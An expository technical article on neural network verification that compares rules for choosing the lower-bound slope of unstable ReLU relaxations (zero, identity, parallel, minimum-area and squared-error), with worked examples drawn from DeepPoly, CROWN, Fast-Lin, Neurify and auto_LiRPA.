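# Choosing the lower-bound slope of unstable ReLU relaxations

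## How an unstable ReLU is bounded by two lines

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the task as proving F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F is a single number computed from the network's outputs and a box is a region in which each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. In image classification, the box might hold every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, while F is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. If F stays above zero across the box, no change of at most ε per pixel can make the rival class outscore the correct one. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such proofs per picture, one for each rival class.

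There are too many permitted inputs to try one by one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2^784 images. Gradient-based attacks search for a misclassified input more selectively, but they can miss one that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 attack steps with 10 random restarts failed on an image of an "eight", although an exhaustive search found a permitted alteration that the network classified as a "two".

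Exact verifiers exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of them, Reluplex, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Fast verifiers instead compute a provable lower bound on the minimum of F. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one can mean either that the network violates the property or that the bound is too loose. The usefulness of a fast verifier therefore depends on how loose its bounds are.

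### The two lines

Most of the looseness comes from the ReLU, the function max(0, z) that each hidden neuron applies to its pre-activation z. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Suppose the verifier has already proved that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can represent the ReLU exactly with a single line. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single line can match the ReLU because its graph bends at z = 0.

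The remedy is to trap the bent graph between two straight ones. For the upper line, join the graph's endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so it lies on or below this chord:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any other line above the ReLU must have height at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, so it lies on or above the chord everywhere in between. Since the chord is the tightest upper line at every z in this range, there is no upper slope to choose.

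The lower bound can be any line αz with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. Where z is positive, the ReLU equals z, and αz ≤ z requires α ≤ 1. Where z is negative, the ReLU equals 0, and αz ≤ 0 requires α ≥ 0. An unstable neuron's pre-activation range includes both signs, so both conditions apply, and together they are sufficient. Singh and colleagues prove this as a lemma for their verifier, DeepPoly, writing λ for α. The same range appears in CROWN, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues.

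Every lower line worth using has the form αz with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. A valid lower line must pass through or below the origin. If it passes below the origin and its slope is between 0 and 1, raising it to the origin tightens it and keeps it valid. If its slope is greater than 1, it lies at or below the line z (α = 1) on the whole interval from l to u, and if its slope is negative, it lies at or below the line 0 (α = 0) there.

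No single slope α makes the lower line αz tightest at every z. Let l = −1 and u = 3, so that the upper line is ¾(z + 1). At z = 2 the ReLU outputs 2, which the line with α = 1 matches and the line with α = 0 underestimates by 2. At z = −1 the ReLU outputs 0, which the line with α = 0 matches and the line with α = 1 underestimates by 1. Raising α therefore tightens the bound for positive z and loosens it for negative z. Fixed rules set α to 0, to 1 or to the slope of the upper line, or choose it by comparing the areas between the upper and lower bounds.

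### Back-substitution and the sign rule

Two lines per neuron are useful because a verifier can substitute them into a larger expression. Take a network with one hidden layer and let the quantity of interest be

F(x) = w₁ReLU(z₁) + … + wₖReLU(zₖ) + b

where each zⱼ is itself a linear expression in the inputs. To bound F from below, every term must become something no larger than itself. If wⱼ is positive, the verifier replaces ReLU(zⱼ) by its lower line αⱼzⱼ. If wⱼ is negative, the term is smallest when the ReLU is largest, so the upper line goes in. An upper-bound query reverses the two assignments. This sign rule has a consequence for everything that follows: in a lower-bound query, the lower slope of an unstable neuron matters only if its coefficient is positive. The remaining unstable neurons contribute through their upper lines, and changing their α changes nothing directly.

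After the replacement, F has a lower bound that is linear in the zⱼ. Writing out each zⱼ in terms of the inputs turns it into a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c, and like terms from different neurons can now cancel. What remains is to minimise a linear expression over a box, which needs no search: each input goes to the low end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative. For a box with centre x⁰ and half-width ε in every coordinate, the minimum is

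a₁x⁰₁ + … + aₙx⁰ₙ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Zhang and colleagues give the general version, in which a different norm replaces the sum of absolute values when the size of the perturbation is measured in another way.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the first hidden layer has pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2, so both neurons are unstable, and each has the upper line ½z + 1. The neurons' outputs, s₁ and s₂, have positive coefficients in the sum s₁ + s₂, so its upper bound uses their upper lines and does not depend on their lower slopes. Adding the upper lines gives ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

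A lower bound on the difference s₁ − s₂ uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second. This gives α₁(x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which equals (α₁ − ½)x₁ + (α₁ + ½)x₂ − 1. Its minimum over the box is −2 for any α₁ up to ½ and −1 − 2α₁ beyond that, so a slope of 1 gives −3. The upper bound on the same difference uses α₂ instead of α₁. A verifier can also use different slopes for the same neuron in different queries, since each bound is valid on its own.

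The following table gives the values for all four queries on this layer. Its last two columns show the bounds from interval arithmetic, explained below, and the true extremes.

| Query | Lower slopes that matter | Bound by back-substitution | Interval bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of s₁ + s₂ | none | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower bound of s₁ + s₂ | α₁ and α₂ | −2 × the larger slope | 0 | 0 |
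| Lower bound of s₁ − s₂ | α₁ | −2 if α₁ ≤ ½, otherwise −1 − 2α₁ | −2 | −2 |
| Upper bound of s₁ − s₂ | α₂ | 2 if α₂ ≤ ½, otherwise 1 + 2α₂ | 2 | 2 |

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. At each layer it checks the signs of the current coefficients, which already include the effect of the lines chosen in later layers. It also needs l and u for every unstable neuron, and it can get them by treating each pre-activation as a separate query, starting from the first layer. This makes the cost of the full procedure grow with the square of the number of layers, as Roth (2021) explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*. It also means that slopes affect the final bound indirectly, through the l and u of later neurons.

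The form of the final query also affects the bound. In the full example of Singh and colleagues, which has a second hidden layer, the first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting the worst cases gives a lower bound of −1 for the difference, which is too low to prove that the first output is always larger. Back-substituting the difference as one expression cancels a neuron that feeds both outputs and raises the lower bound to 1. This proves that the network's classification is constant over the whole box, using the same lines as before.

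### Intervals and triangles

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get bounds. It keeps no linear expressions, only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For a weighted sum, IBP computes each bound by taking the worst end of every incoming interval according to the sign of its weight. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends. An unstable neuron thus gets the interval from 0 to u, which is the same as bounding it by two horizontal lines. Gowal and colleagues say IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. IBP ignores the dependence between neurons. In the example above, it lets both neurons reach 2 at once and returns an upper bound of 4 for their sum, although z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

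Back-substitution keeps that dependence, and Li and colleagues describe its bounds as much tighter than those of plain IBP. This is usually true, but not for every choice of slope. A badly chosen lower line can loosen the bounds by more than keeping the dependence tightens them. In the second row of the table, IBP finds the exact answer, 0, while back-substitution with a slope of 1 on either neuron returns −2. The comparison also depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks specifically to have tight interval bounds, and reached higher verified accuracies than methods built on tighter relaxations.

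*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the triangle relaxation for a solver that combines logical search with linear programming. This relaxation keeps both extreme lower lines, so the neuron's output s must satisfy s ≥ 0, s ≥ z and s ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. Any single lower line with slope α admits points outside the triangle. These include negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces, if α is above 0, and outputs less than z for positive z if α is below 1.

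Back-substitution replaces each neuron with one expression, so keeping both lower lines would multiply the number of expressions. A lower-bound query on s₁ + s₂ would split into four, and Singh and colleagues note that p unstable neurons with positive coefficients give 2^p. A hundred such neurons would produce about 10^30. A linear program can impose both constraints on every neuron without listing the combinations, and with l and u held fixed its bound is at least as tight as any that a choice of lower slopes can produce. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) study this limit at length in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. But obtaining the best l and u this way means solving linear programs for every hidden neuron, and Roth observes that deep networks can easily have millions. On networks small enough to compare, Zhang and colleagues found the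 full set of linear programs orders of magnitude slower than CROWN. A propagation method therefore keeps one lower line and has to pick its slope.

### Three measures of tightness

Comparisons of slopes use one of three measures. The most direct is the output bound. With the network, the box and the query fixed, the better slopes are those that give the higher lower bound on F. This isolates the effect of the relaxation, but the bound's scale depends on the network's scores, so a gain of 0.5 may be decisive on one network and trivial on another.

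The certified radius measures tightness in the units of the input. It is the largest perturbation size ε for which the method still proves that the prediction cannot change. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, increasing ε after a successful proof and reducing it after a failed one. All the pre-activation bounds must be recomputed for each ε, because a wider box changes l and u and can make stable neurons unstable. So a given percentage gain in the output bound at one ε does not produce the same percentage gain in radius.

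The number of inputs verified at a fixed ε comes closest to what a user wants to know. Roth cites an experiment in which a method that relaxes several ReLUs jointly certified 506 input regions, while an older single-neuron method certified 316 on the same network. However, the count changes only when a bound crosses zero. Raising F's lower bound from −5 to −1 leaves it unchanged, but a tiny improvement can raise it if many inputs have bounds just below zero. The count also depends on the verifier and its time limit. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver for their reported error rates because the figure varies greatly with the verification method. When the solver ran past 10 minutes, they used a linear program instead, and they counted any input that neither could settle as attackable.

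## The zero, identity and parallel slopes

A fixed rule applies one formula for the lower slope to every unstable neuron: α = 0 (the zero slope), α = 1 (the identity slope) or α = u/(u − l) (the parallel slope, which matches the upper line). One way to compare these rules on a single neuron is to measure how far the lower line falls below the ReLU's graph. This gap, the vertical error, is

ReLU(z) − αz = α|z| for negative z, and (1 − α)z for positive z

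The error is 0 at z = 0 and grows in proportion to the distance from 0 on either side, so its largest value lies at one end of the range:

largest vertical error = the greater of α|l| and (1 − α)u

The examples below use a mostly positive range, from −1 to 2, and its mirror image, from −2 to 1.

### Zero slope

With α = 0, the lower line is the horizontal axis. It matches the ReLU for every negative z, but for positive z its error is z, which can be as large as u. The largest error is therefore 2 on the range from −1 to 2 and 1 on the range from −2 to 1.

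The zero-slope line is never negative, and neither is a ReLU's output. If the query is the neuron's output alone, this line gives a lower bound of 0, while any larger slope α gives αl, which is negative.

The zero slope drops the output's dependence on the input. In a lower-bound query, an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient disappears from the expression, so it cannot cancel against other terms. Suppose a query contains ReLU(z) − z, where the −z comes from another path through the network. The true value is never negative, but the zero slope leaves only −z, whose minimum is −u.

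*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the zero slope for every unstable ReLU. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a controlled system, such as a drone. If the function meets certain conditions, every state with a non-negative value is safe, and suitable control inputs can keep the system in those states indefinitely. To check these conditions when the function is a neural network, the method computes linear bounds on the network's output and gradient over small regions of the state space, then subdivides regions to tighten the bounds.

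Subdivision makes the choice of slope less important. A smaller region usually narrows the range of z, and once that range no longer includes both signs, the neuron is stable. A verifier that subdivides can therefore make up for a loose lower line with more subdivisions, though this takes more computation.

The same paper covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with 0. For an unstable neuron, the lower line has that constant as its slope. This corresponds to choosing slope 0 for the ordinary ReLU, since in both cases the lower line extends the left-hand branch of the graph.

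### Identity slope

With α = 1, the lower line is z, as if the neuron had no ReLU. The line is exact for positive z, and for negative z its error is |z|, which is at most |l|. The largest error is 1 on the range from −1 to 2 and 2 on the range from −2 to 1, whereas the zero slope's largest errors on these ranges are 2 and 1.

The identity slope keeps the full dependence on the input. In the query ReLU(z) − z, the two terms cancel, giving the exact lower bound of 0. But the line allows outputs as low as l. On the range from −2 to 1, the neuron's real output lies between 0 and 1, yet a lower-bound query can use a value of −2.

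Zhang and colleagues give 0, 1 and u/(u − l) as examples of valid lower slopes. In CROWN's experiments, they follow the minimum-area rule and use a slope of 1 only for neurons whose u is at least |l|.

### Parallel slope

Raising α increases the error at the lower end, α|l|, and reduces the error at the upper end, (1 − α)u. The greater of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal. Setting α|l| = (1 − α)u gives α = u/(u + |l|), which is the same as u/(u − l) because l is negative. So the parallel slope has the smallest largest error of any valid slope:

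u|l|/(u − l)

On the range from −1 to 2, the parallel slope is 2/3. The error is 2/3 × 1 at the lower end and 1/3 × 2 at the upper end, so it is 2/3 at both. On the range from −2 to 1, the slope is 1/3 and the largest error is again 2/3. On each range, the better of the zero and identity slopes has a larger maximum error of 1.

The parallel slope can at most halve the largest error of the better of the zero and identity slopes. That error is the smaller of |l| and u. With the parallel slope, it is multiplied by max(|l|, u)/(|l| + u), which is at least ½ and below 1. On a range from −1 to 1, the largest error falls from 1 to 0.5. On a range from −0.1 to 1.9, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.095.

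The parallel line touches the ReLU's graph only at z = 0 and has some error everywhere else, whereas the zero slope is exact for negative z and the identity slope for positive z. The parallel slope allows negative outputs only down to αl, which partly keeps the zero slope's nonnegativity. It also partly keeps the identity slope's dependence on z, with a smaller coefficient. For ReLU(z) − z on the range from −1 to 2, the parallel slope gives the lower bound −z/3, whose minimum is −2/3. The zero slope gives a minimum of −2 and the identity slope gives 0.

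*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls the relaxation with the parallel slope the tightest achievable because its maximum distance from the true function is the smallest. This slope does minimize the largest error at one neuron, but that does not guarantee the tightest output bound. In the earlier example with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both parallel slopes are ½. They give a lower bound of −1 for s₁ + s₂, while the zero slope gives the exact answer, 0. Minimizing the largest error at each neuron separately need not help, because the query's minimum may occur at a z where the error is not the largest.

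### One coefficient matrix for two bounds

The parallel slope also saves computation, and this was the reason for its use in Fast-Lin, the verifier that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced. With α = u/(u − l), the two lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ αz + α|l|

The two parallel lines differ only by the constant α|l|, which equals the largest error derived above, u|l|/(u − l). In a query w₁ReLU(z₁) + … + wₖReLU(zₖ), each unstable neuron therefore contributes wⱼαⱼzⱼ to both the lower and the upper bound. The constant wⱼαⱼ|lⱼ| goes into the upper bound if wⱼ is positive and into the lower bound if wⱼ is negative.

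For the difference s₁ − s₂ from the earlier example, back-substitution with both slopes at ½ gives a lower bound of x₂ − 1 and an upper bound of x₂ + 1. The two bounds have the same coefficients, so the verifier needs to compute them only once. With zero slopes, the lower bound is −½x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 and the upper bound is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1, which requires two sets of coefficients. Both choices give a range of −2 to 2 over the box, so the parallel slopes save computation here without widening the range.

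In a deeper network, Fast-Lin collects the slopes of each layer in a diagonal matrix D. The entry is the parallel slope for an unstable neuron, 1 for an always-active neuron, and 0 for an always-inactive neuron. To substitute backwards through a layer, Fast-Lin multiplies the current coefficients by the layer's weight matrix and by the D of the layer before it. No entry of D depends on the sign of a coefficient, so Fast-Lin can use one chain of matrix products for both bounds of every query on a layer. It can also store the product of a layer's weights and the preceding D and reuse it when bounding the next layer.

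When the upper and lower slopes differ, the sign rule can give the same neuron different slopes in different queries. CROWN therefore keeps two coefficient matrices, one for lower bounds and one for upper bounds. Zhang and colleagues note that the two matrices are identical in the special case of Fast-Lin.

The saving matters most for hidden neurons, which need both bounds, whereas the final proof needs only one. Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on a four-layer MNIST network and a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs). CROWN with the minimum-area rule took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, roughly what one would expect from carrying two matrices instead of one.

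The speedup over linear programming is much larger. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues measured an average of 156 milliseconds per image for Fast-Lin and 20.8 seconds for their linear-programming baseline. Fast-Lin's certified radius was about 9% smaller. Most of the speedup comes from using a single lower line per neuron, which CROWN also does, and the parallel slope accounts for only the factor of about two.

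### Parallelograms and zonotopes

DeepZ, a verifier that Singh and others published before DeepPoly, needs parallel lines for a different reason. It represents a layer's possible values as a zonotope, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise variables that each range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share noise variables, which preserves dependence between them. A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so a zonotope passes through the linear part of a layer without loss.

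The ReLU is harder to represent because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and the triangle relaxation is not. Between z = l and z = u, however, two parallel lines enclose a parallelogram, which does have this symmetry. Writing h for the vertical distance u|l|/(u − l) and e for a new noise variable, the neuron's output becomes

s = αz + ½h + ½he

For z between −1 and 2, this is s = ⅔z + ⅓ + ⅓e. The corners of the parallelogram are (−1, −2/3), (−1, 0), (2, 4/3) and (2, 2). One new noise variable per unstable neuron is enough to cover every output the ReLU can produce.

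Any lower slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid parallelogram if the parallel upper line lies above αz by at least the largest vertical error. For a given α, the smallest such parallelogram has an area equal to that error multiplied by the width of the range, u − l, so minimising the largest error also minimises the area. The parallel slope does this, which makes it the best choice among parallelograms. The smallest parallelogram for α = 0 is the rectangle with outputs from 0 to u, which is the relaxation used in IBP. The minimum-area rule gives a different answer because it keeps the upper line fixed and varies only the lower slope.

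Salman and colleagues group DeepZ, Fast-Lin and Wang and colleagues' Neurify as methods whose upper and lower lines have equal slopes. Roth likewise says that the equal-slope relaxation recovers Fast-Lin and is equivalent to DeepZ.

### The dual bound and Neurify

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, arrived at the same slope through linear programming. The adversarial polytope is the set of all final-layer outputs that a permitted change to the input can produce. Their method encloses it in a larger convex set and checks that the predicted class is the same throughout the larger set. The method can also flag suspicious inputs. It never misses an adversarial example of the permitted size, though it may raise false alarms.

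Wong and Kolter avoid solving a linear program for each bound by working with its dual. For a minimisation problem, this is a companion maximisation problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Better values give a tighter bound, but a verifier can skip the search and set them by formula. According to Weng and colleagues, one such formula in Wong and Kolter's paper produces exactly the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin. Weng and colleagues call this a coincidence, since they chose their lines for efficiency while Wong and Kolter justify the choice quite differently. The agreement is not evidence that the slope gives the tightest bounds, because other permitted dual values would be equally valid.

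Neurify works forwards from the input and stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each pre-activation. It applies the parallel formula to each expression separately, using that expression's range over the box. In the first hidden layer the two expressions coincide, so the lines are parallel, but in later layers the expressions can differ. If the lower expression ranges from −2 to 1 and the upper one from −1 to 3, the lower slope is 1/3 and the upper slope is 3/4. The lower line is still valid because its slope lies between 0 and 1, but the two lines are no longer parallel, so a single set of coefficients cannot represent both.

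Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's relaxation removes on average 59.64% more overestimation error than the symbolic interval analysis of ReluVal, an earlier verifier. ReluVal replaced the output of an unstable neuron with the plain interval from 0 to u, as IBP does. Neurify changed both the upper and lower lines, so this percentage does not isolate the benefit of the lower slope. A comparison with a relaxation that had the same sloped upper line but a zero lower slope would have isolated it.

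Neurify also depends less on its initial slopes than Fast-Lin does. When the first bounds fail to prove a property, Neurify picks an influential unstable neuron and splits the problem into a case with z > 0 and a case with z ≤ 0. Neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. Neurify then passes both cases to a linear solver and splits on further neurons if necessary. A poor slope can therefore lead to extra splits in Neurify, whereas Fast-Lin has no later step that could tighten a loose bound.

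### The options in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, a documentation page for a software library that computes bounds of this kind, lists five settings for the lower slope of unstable ReLUs. The following table gives the slope under each setting and the resulting largest vertical error on the two example ranges.

| Option | Lower slope | z from −1 to 2 | z from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
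| adaptive (default) | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 0, error 1 |
| same-slope | u/(u − l) | slope 2/3, error 2/3 | slope 1/3, error 2/3 |
| zero-lb | 0 | slope 0, error 2 | slope 0, error 1 |
| one-lb | 1 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 2 |
| reversed-adaptive | 0 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 1 | slope 0, error 2 | slope 1, error 2 |

The adaptive option is the minimum-area rule. The reversed-adaptive option is the opposite choice at every neuron, and its largest error is the greater of |l| and u, which is the largest error any valid slope can produce.

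The conditions in the table differ from the documentation, in which both adaptive options switch when the upper slope is "greater than one". An unstable neuron's upper slope, u/(u − l), is always less than one because l is negative. Taken literally, this wording would make the adaptive option always choose 0 and the reversed option always choose 1, duplicating zero-lb and one-lb. The documentation refers to the CROWN paper for the adaptive option, and the paper's condition, u ≥ |l|, is equivalent to an upper slope of at least one half.

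## The minimum-area rule of DeepPoly and CROWN

The parallel slope minimises the largest vertical error, which depends only on the two ends of a neuron's range. DeepPoly and CROWN instead choose the lower slope that minimises the area between the lower and upper lines, which takes the whole range into account. A slope of 0 or 1 always achieves this minimum.

### The area between the two lines

The upper line, the lower line αz and the verticals at z = l and z = u enclose a trapezoid. Its parallel sides are the gaps between the two lines at the ends of the range. The upper line meets the ReLU there, so the gaps are the vertical errors α|l| and (1 − α)u. The area is the width of the range times the average of the two gaps:

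area = (u − l)/2 · (α|l| + (1 − α)u) = (u − l)/2 · (u − α(u + l))

The last expression is linear in α, which appears only in a product with u + l. If u > |l|, the area shrinks as α increases, so the best slope is 1. If u < |l|, the area grows as α increases, so the best slope is 0. If u = |l|, α drops out and every slope gives the same area.

The following table gives the area for each fixed slope on three ranges. The last row adds the triangle relaxation for comparison.

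| Lower slope | Area | z from −1 to 2 | z from −2 to 1 | z from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | u(u − l)/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| identity | −l(u − l)/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| parallel | −lu | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| both 0 and z (triangle) | −lu/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The parallel slope always leaves exactly twice the area of the triangle, so the minimum-area rule can at most halve the parallel slope's area. It comes closest to doing so on lopsided ranges. For z between −0.1 and 1.9, the identity slope leaves an area of 0.1, the parallel slope 0.19 and the triangle 0.095. On this range, the parallel slope nearly doubles the identity slope's area but barely reduces the largest error. On a balanced range such as −1 to 1, the parallel slope halves the largest error and leaves the same area as the identity slope.

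### Two routes to the same rule

Singh and colleagues start from the triangle relaxation, whose two lower edges are 0 and z. DeepPoly can keep only one lower line per neuron, so they keep the edge that leaves less area. This gives slope 0 when u ≤ |l| and slope 1 otherwise. No slope in between leaves a smaller area, because the area is linear in the slope α.

Zhang and colleagues measure a different area for CROWN, the one between the lower line and the ReLU itself. It consists of two triangles, one on each side of z = 0:

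½αl² + ½(1 − α)u²

This leaves out the triangle relaxation, the region between the ReLU and the upper line. Its area, ½u|l|, does not depend on α, so the same slope minimises both measures. CROWN uses a slope of 1 when u ≥ |l| and 0 when u < |l|. Zhang and colleagues call this choice adaptive and attribute CROWN's larger certified radii than Fast-Lin's to it. The auto_LiRPA documentation also recommends this rule for users who go on to optimise the slopes.

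In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) use the trapezoid formula to write out the minimisation of the area over all slopes from 0 to 1. Their networks label each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. The minimum-area rule applies unchanged because the area at a neuron depends only on l, u and α.

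The three papers differ only when u = |l|, where DeepPoly uses the zero slope and the other two use the identity slope. Both slopes give the same area in this case, but the final bounds may differ. In the example network of Singh and colleagues, both neurons of the first hidden layer have l = −2 and u = 2. Their successful proof uses zero slopes for these neurons, which keeps the lower bound on the sum of their outputs at 0, so the neuron that receives this sum is stable.

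Under CROWN's convention, both first-layer neurons get the identity slope, and the lower bound on their sum falls to −2. The upper bound stays at 3, so the next neuron becomes unstable and gets the identity slope too. The lower bound on the difference between the outputs falls from 1 to −1, so the proof fails. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, but a neuron with a range from −2 to 2.001 would get the identity slope under either convention.

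### Rounding and the midpoint tangent

The upper line's slope is at least ½ when u ≥ |l|, so the minimum-area rule rounds the parallel slope to 0 or 1.

Equivalently, the rule uses the tangent to the ReLU at the midpoint of the range, c = (l + u)/2, as the lower line. When u > |l|, the midpoint is positive and the tangent is the line z. When u < |l|, the midpoint is negative and the tangent is the line 0. At c = 0 the ReLU bends, and every line αz with a slope from 0 to 1 touches it there without rising above it. boundlab, a software library for bounding neural networks, implements the rule by computing the midpoint and setting the slope to 1 if the midpoint is at least 0, which agrees with CROWN when u = |l|.

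The midpoint c matters because the area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at c. To minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU, the line must therefore be as high as possible at c. It cannot be higher than the ReLU there, and the tangent at c reaches that height. The same argument works for any convex activation function, including smooth ones such as softplus, whose midpoint tangent can have any slope between 0 and 1.

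In the first hidden layer, the midpoint c is the neuron's pre-activation at the centre of the input box, because each pre-activation is linear in the inputs and the box is symmetric about its centre. If the box is centred on a photograph, the rule gives the identity slope to the unstable neurons that are on for that photograph and the zero slope to those that are off. Widening the box equally in every direction makes more neurons unstable but does not change the slope of those that were already unstable.

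This does not hold in later layers, where l and u come from relaxed bounds that may be looser on one side than the other. The midpoint can then differ from the neuron's value at the centre of the box, and can even have the opposite sign.

### What the area averages

Dividing the area by the width u − l gives the average gap between the two lines. When l = −1 and u = 2, the average gap is 1 with the zero slope, 0.5 with the identity slope and 2/3 with the parallel slope. The rule thus minimises the expected gap for a pre-activation uniformly distributed between l and u.

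Few pre-activations are likely to be uniform. A weighted sum of many independently varying inputs falls near the middle of its range far more often than near the ends. However, the rule does not need uniformity. For any distribution of z, the expected error of the lower line is

α × (average of |z|, counting positive z as 0) + (1 − α) × (average of z, counting negative z as 0)

The average error is again linear in α. It is smallest at α = 1 if the mean of z is positive and at α = 0 if the mean is negative. The minimum-area rule therefore minimises the average error whenever the mean of z has the same sign as the midpoint. This is always true in the first hidden layer when inputs are drawn uniformly from the box, because the mean then equals the midpoint.

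A more serious objection is that a verifier's final lower bound is a minimum, which occurs at a corner of the box, rather than an average. Only the error at that corner matters at each neuron, and a lower line with a small average error can still be far from the ReLU there.

### Other error measures

Averaging the error is one choice among many. Squaring it first gives large errors more weight. The total squared error of the lower line over the range is

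α²|l|³/3 + (1 − α)²u³/3

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α|l|³ = (1 − α)u³, so the best slope is

α = u³/(u³ + |l|³)

This slope is 8/9 when l = −1 and u = 2, and 1/9 when l = −2 and u = 1. Unlike the minimum-area slope, it varies continuously with l and u, and it equals ½ when u = |l|.

The same calculation works for the error raised to any power p above 1. The best slope then satisfies

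α/(1 − α) = (u/|l|)^((p + 1)/(p − 1))

As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the slope approaches 0 or 1, as under the minimum-area rule. As p grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the slope approaches the parallel slope, u/(u + |l|).

| Error minimised | Exponent of u/(−l) | Slope for z from −1 to 2 | Slope for z from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| average error (p = 1) | infinite | 1 | 0 |
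| average squared error (p = 2) | 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| average cubed error (p = 3) | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| largest error (p → ∞) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under all these measures, the best slope is above ½ when u exceeds |l| and below ½ when it does not, but its distance from ½ depends on the measure. Every slope in the table gives a valid bound, so the powers have to be compared by the output bounds they produce.

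### A smaller area with a looser bound

The minimum-area rule can fail on a network with a single neuron. Let y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 2. The relaxation has an area of 1.5 with the identity slope and 3 with the zero slope, so the rule uses the identity slope. This gives y ≥ x, and therefore y ≥ −1, while the zero slope would give the exact bound y ≥ 0. The identity slope has the smaller area because it has no error for positive x, but the line y = x is lowest at x = −1, where its error is largest.

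DeepPoly stores −1 as the numerical lower bound of this neuron's output. Singh and colleagues explain that storing 0 would be incorrect in their framework, because the stored interval must contain every value that the two lines allow. A verifier without this requirement could store 0, but this would not help a later query that substitutes x for the neuron's output and continues back to the inputs, because the substitution does not use the stored number.

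In this example, IBP gives the exact bound and the minimum-area rule does not. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves that CROWN is always tighter than IBP if the bounding lines are chosen appropriately. Using the zero slope at every unstable neuron is enough to make CROWN at least as tight, because the lower line is then the same as IBP's and the upper line never rises above IBP's bound of u. The minimum-area rule lacks this guarantee because it can choose the identity slope, which allows outputs below 0.

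### The jump at u = |l|

When u rises past |l|, the minimum area changes continuously but the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a narrower input range can produce a looser bound.

In the same network with x between −1 and 0.9, u is smaller than |l|, so the rule uses the zero slope and proves y ≥ 0. If the range shrinks to −0.8 to 0.9, u is larger than |l|, so the rule switches to the identity slope and proves only y ≥ −0.8. The area falls from 0.855 to 0.68, but the bound gets worse. The bound y ≥ 0 still holds because the smaller range lies inside the larger one, but the rule no longer proves it.

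The following table gives the lower bound on y under five choices of slope.

| Lower slope | x from −1 to 0.9 | x from −0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 |
| identity | −1 | −0.8 |
| parallel | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| squared-error | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| minimum-area | 0 | −0.8 |

The parallel slope gives the bound −u|l|/(u + |l|), which moves towards 0 whenever either end of the range moves inwards. The squared-error slope removes the jump, which reduces the problem, but its bound still loosens slightly because the slope rises faster than |l| falls.

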